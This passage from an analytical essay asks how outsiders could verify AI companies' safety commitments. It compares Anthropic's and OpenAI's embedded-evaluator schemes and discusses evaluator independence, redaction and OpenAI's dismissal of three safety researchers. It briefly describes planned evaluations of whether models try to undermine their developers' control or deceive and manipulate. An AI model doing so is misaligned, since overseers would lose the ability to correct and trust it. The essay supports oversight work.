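Iraq's suppliers and Volkswagen's customers held evidence that Iraq and Volkswagen could not alter. Some AI commitments leave similar evidence, but several important ones in the table do not. The table's entries are judgements based on who would normally hold each record.

| Commitment | Who outside the company could check it | What they could not see |
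|---|---|---|
| Use a share of computing power for safety research | Chip makers and cloud providers, which know how much the company bought | What the company used it for |
| Let a government institute test a model before release | The institute | Whether the results influenced the decision |
| Keep strong safeguards on a released model | Customers and researchers, who can attack it themselves | The safeguards on versions that only staff use |
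| Report serious incidents promptly | Victims, whose own logs may show the date, and the regulator that receives the report | Incidents that harmed nobody outside |
| Pause training | A cloud or electricity provider that sees demand fall | Which model the company paused, or whether the work moved elsewhere |
| Protect model weights from insiders | Almost nobody, unless a theft comes to light | Whether the protection works |
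| Let safety staff block a release | Nobody without access to staff or internal records | How leaders made the decision |

An observer could adapt the growth-media calculation to computing power. Suppose suppliers' records show that a company had 100 units of computing power, customers' bills account for 60, and the company has declared training runs that used 25. That leaves at most 15 units for safety research. If the company claims 20, either it has counted some work twice or one of its figures is wrong. But a claim of 10 would fit the records even if the company had spent those units on a new product, so the calculation can disprove a claim but not confirm one.

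Suppliers and cloud providers normally have to keep their customers' information confidential, so a regulator would probably need legal powers to collect these records. Even then, outside records reveal the least about decisions inside the company. Somebody needs access to the company's staff and systems to learn whether it tested a model thoroughly or ignored a bad result.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

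In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The table compares what the two companies had introduced by mid-November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
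| Evaluators | Six people from METR, plus others with less access | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access for the evaluators | For METR, similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed subject |
| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access | Pilots, including four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish their findings, but OpenAI can request a delay |
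| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions.

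OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and the company's internal use of models, and ask whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture deception and manipulation. This is similar to the Gujarat colleges' work because Transluce will examine the quality of someone else's measurements.

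Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says the scheme fulfils the accord that companies signed at the White House, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. The accord called only for partnerships with independent auditors or evaluators, so the scheme could satisfy it without meeting Altman's promise. An observer should record the commitment to the accord as begun and Altman's stronger promise as not yet implemented.

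Anthropic's arrangement produced a report within three weeks, which is good evidence that METR's access was real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company told them it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

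METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on what was cut. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures prevent readers from mistaking a heavily cut report for a complete one. But readers still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's word. Apollo Research secured a comparable right at OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

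### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Gujarat's reform took the choice of auditor away from the plant. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and no law requires either company to keep them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

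Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports, so the criticism may underestimate what METR can do by publishing. Anthropic would be embarrassed if METR complained publicly that it had lost access. But this protects METR's access only if METR is willing to complain, and friendships and a shared workplace make that harder.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need fees from any single company. How independent this funding makes METR depends on who the donors are.

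Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason not to embarrass a partner with which it is building a new business.

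Payment is also an issue at OpenAI, and Dobler (2026), in *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus*, treats it as one of the main questions about the scheme. OpenAI's protocol has sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are worth having, but they may achieve little while the inspected company still chooses the inspector, as Gujarat's limit of three years per plant shows. The same may be true of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, if developers can choose their auditors.

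### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company get much of their information from its staff, so their work depends on whether staff feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) gives the company's first explanation, that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

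*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports the researchers' account, which differs from the company's. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' open letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

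Much of both accounts could be true, because the researchers could have acted in the interests of safety and still broken a reasonable rule about sharing documents. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the breach was serious or whether the company would have dismissed someone in another department for the same conduct. The dismissals therefore do not show that OpenAI punishes staff for raising safety concerns, but on Korbak's account, contact with an invited evaluator can contribute to a dismissal, and staff may not know in advance which contact is acceptable.

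That uncertainty makes silence from OpenAI's staff less reassuring. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has broken a commitment, and an employee who knew about it would tell the evaluator 60% of the time. If the evaluator hears nothing, the estimate falls to 29%. If fear of dismissal reduced the chance of speaking to 20%, silence would lower the estimate only to 44%. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

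OpenAI's protocol for the November pilots includes a section on discussions with employees. A clear written rule about what staff may tell assessors would reduce uncertainty, especially if it protected staff from punishment for honest mistakes. The assessors could then report how many interviews they requested, how many took place, and whether a manager was in the room.

### The costs of inspection

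Every evaluator with access to a company's systems adds a risk that its secrets will be leaked or stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it has since gained much deeper access to Anthropic, which makes METR a more attractive target.

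Companies can reasonably insist on some secrecy, and secrecy can sometimes help inspectors too. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, deliberately left the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals out of its published history of Iraq's purchases. Suppliers are probably more willing to share records if they won't be publicly exposed. Redaction becomes a problem when the inspected company alone decides what is confidential, because the person making the cuts can mistake embarrassing facts for commercially sensitive ones. An independent referee could settle disputes by reading the full text without releasing it.

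Inspection also takes money and skilled people. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI yet. Techniques for measuring pollution are settled, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of AI evaluation and its independence. Even an honest evaluator could give false reassurance if the test is poor.

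Honest reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In Gujarat, the plants that cut pollution most were those the regulator was likely to punish. Apollo Research similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations at AI companies "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Copying Gujarat's central fund and repeat checks would be fairly easy because there are few leading AI companies. They could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a body that none of them controls could assign the evaluators. The fund could pay a second team to repeat one in five tests, chosen at random after the original evaluators had submitted their results. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the second team could start by repeating some of METR's tests at each company.
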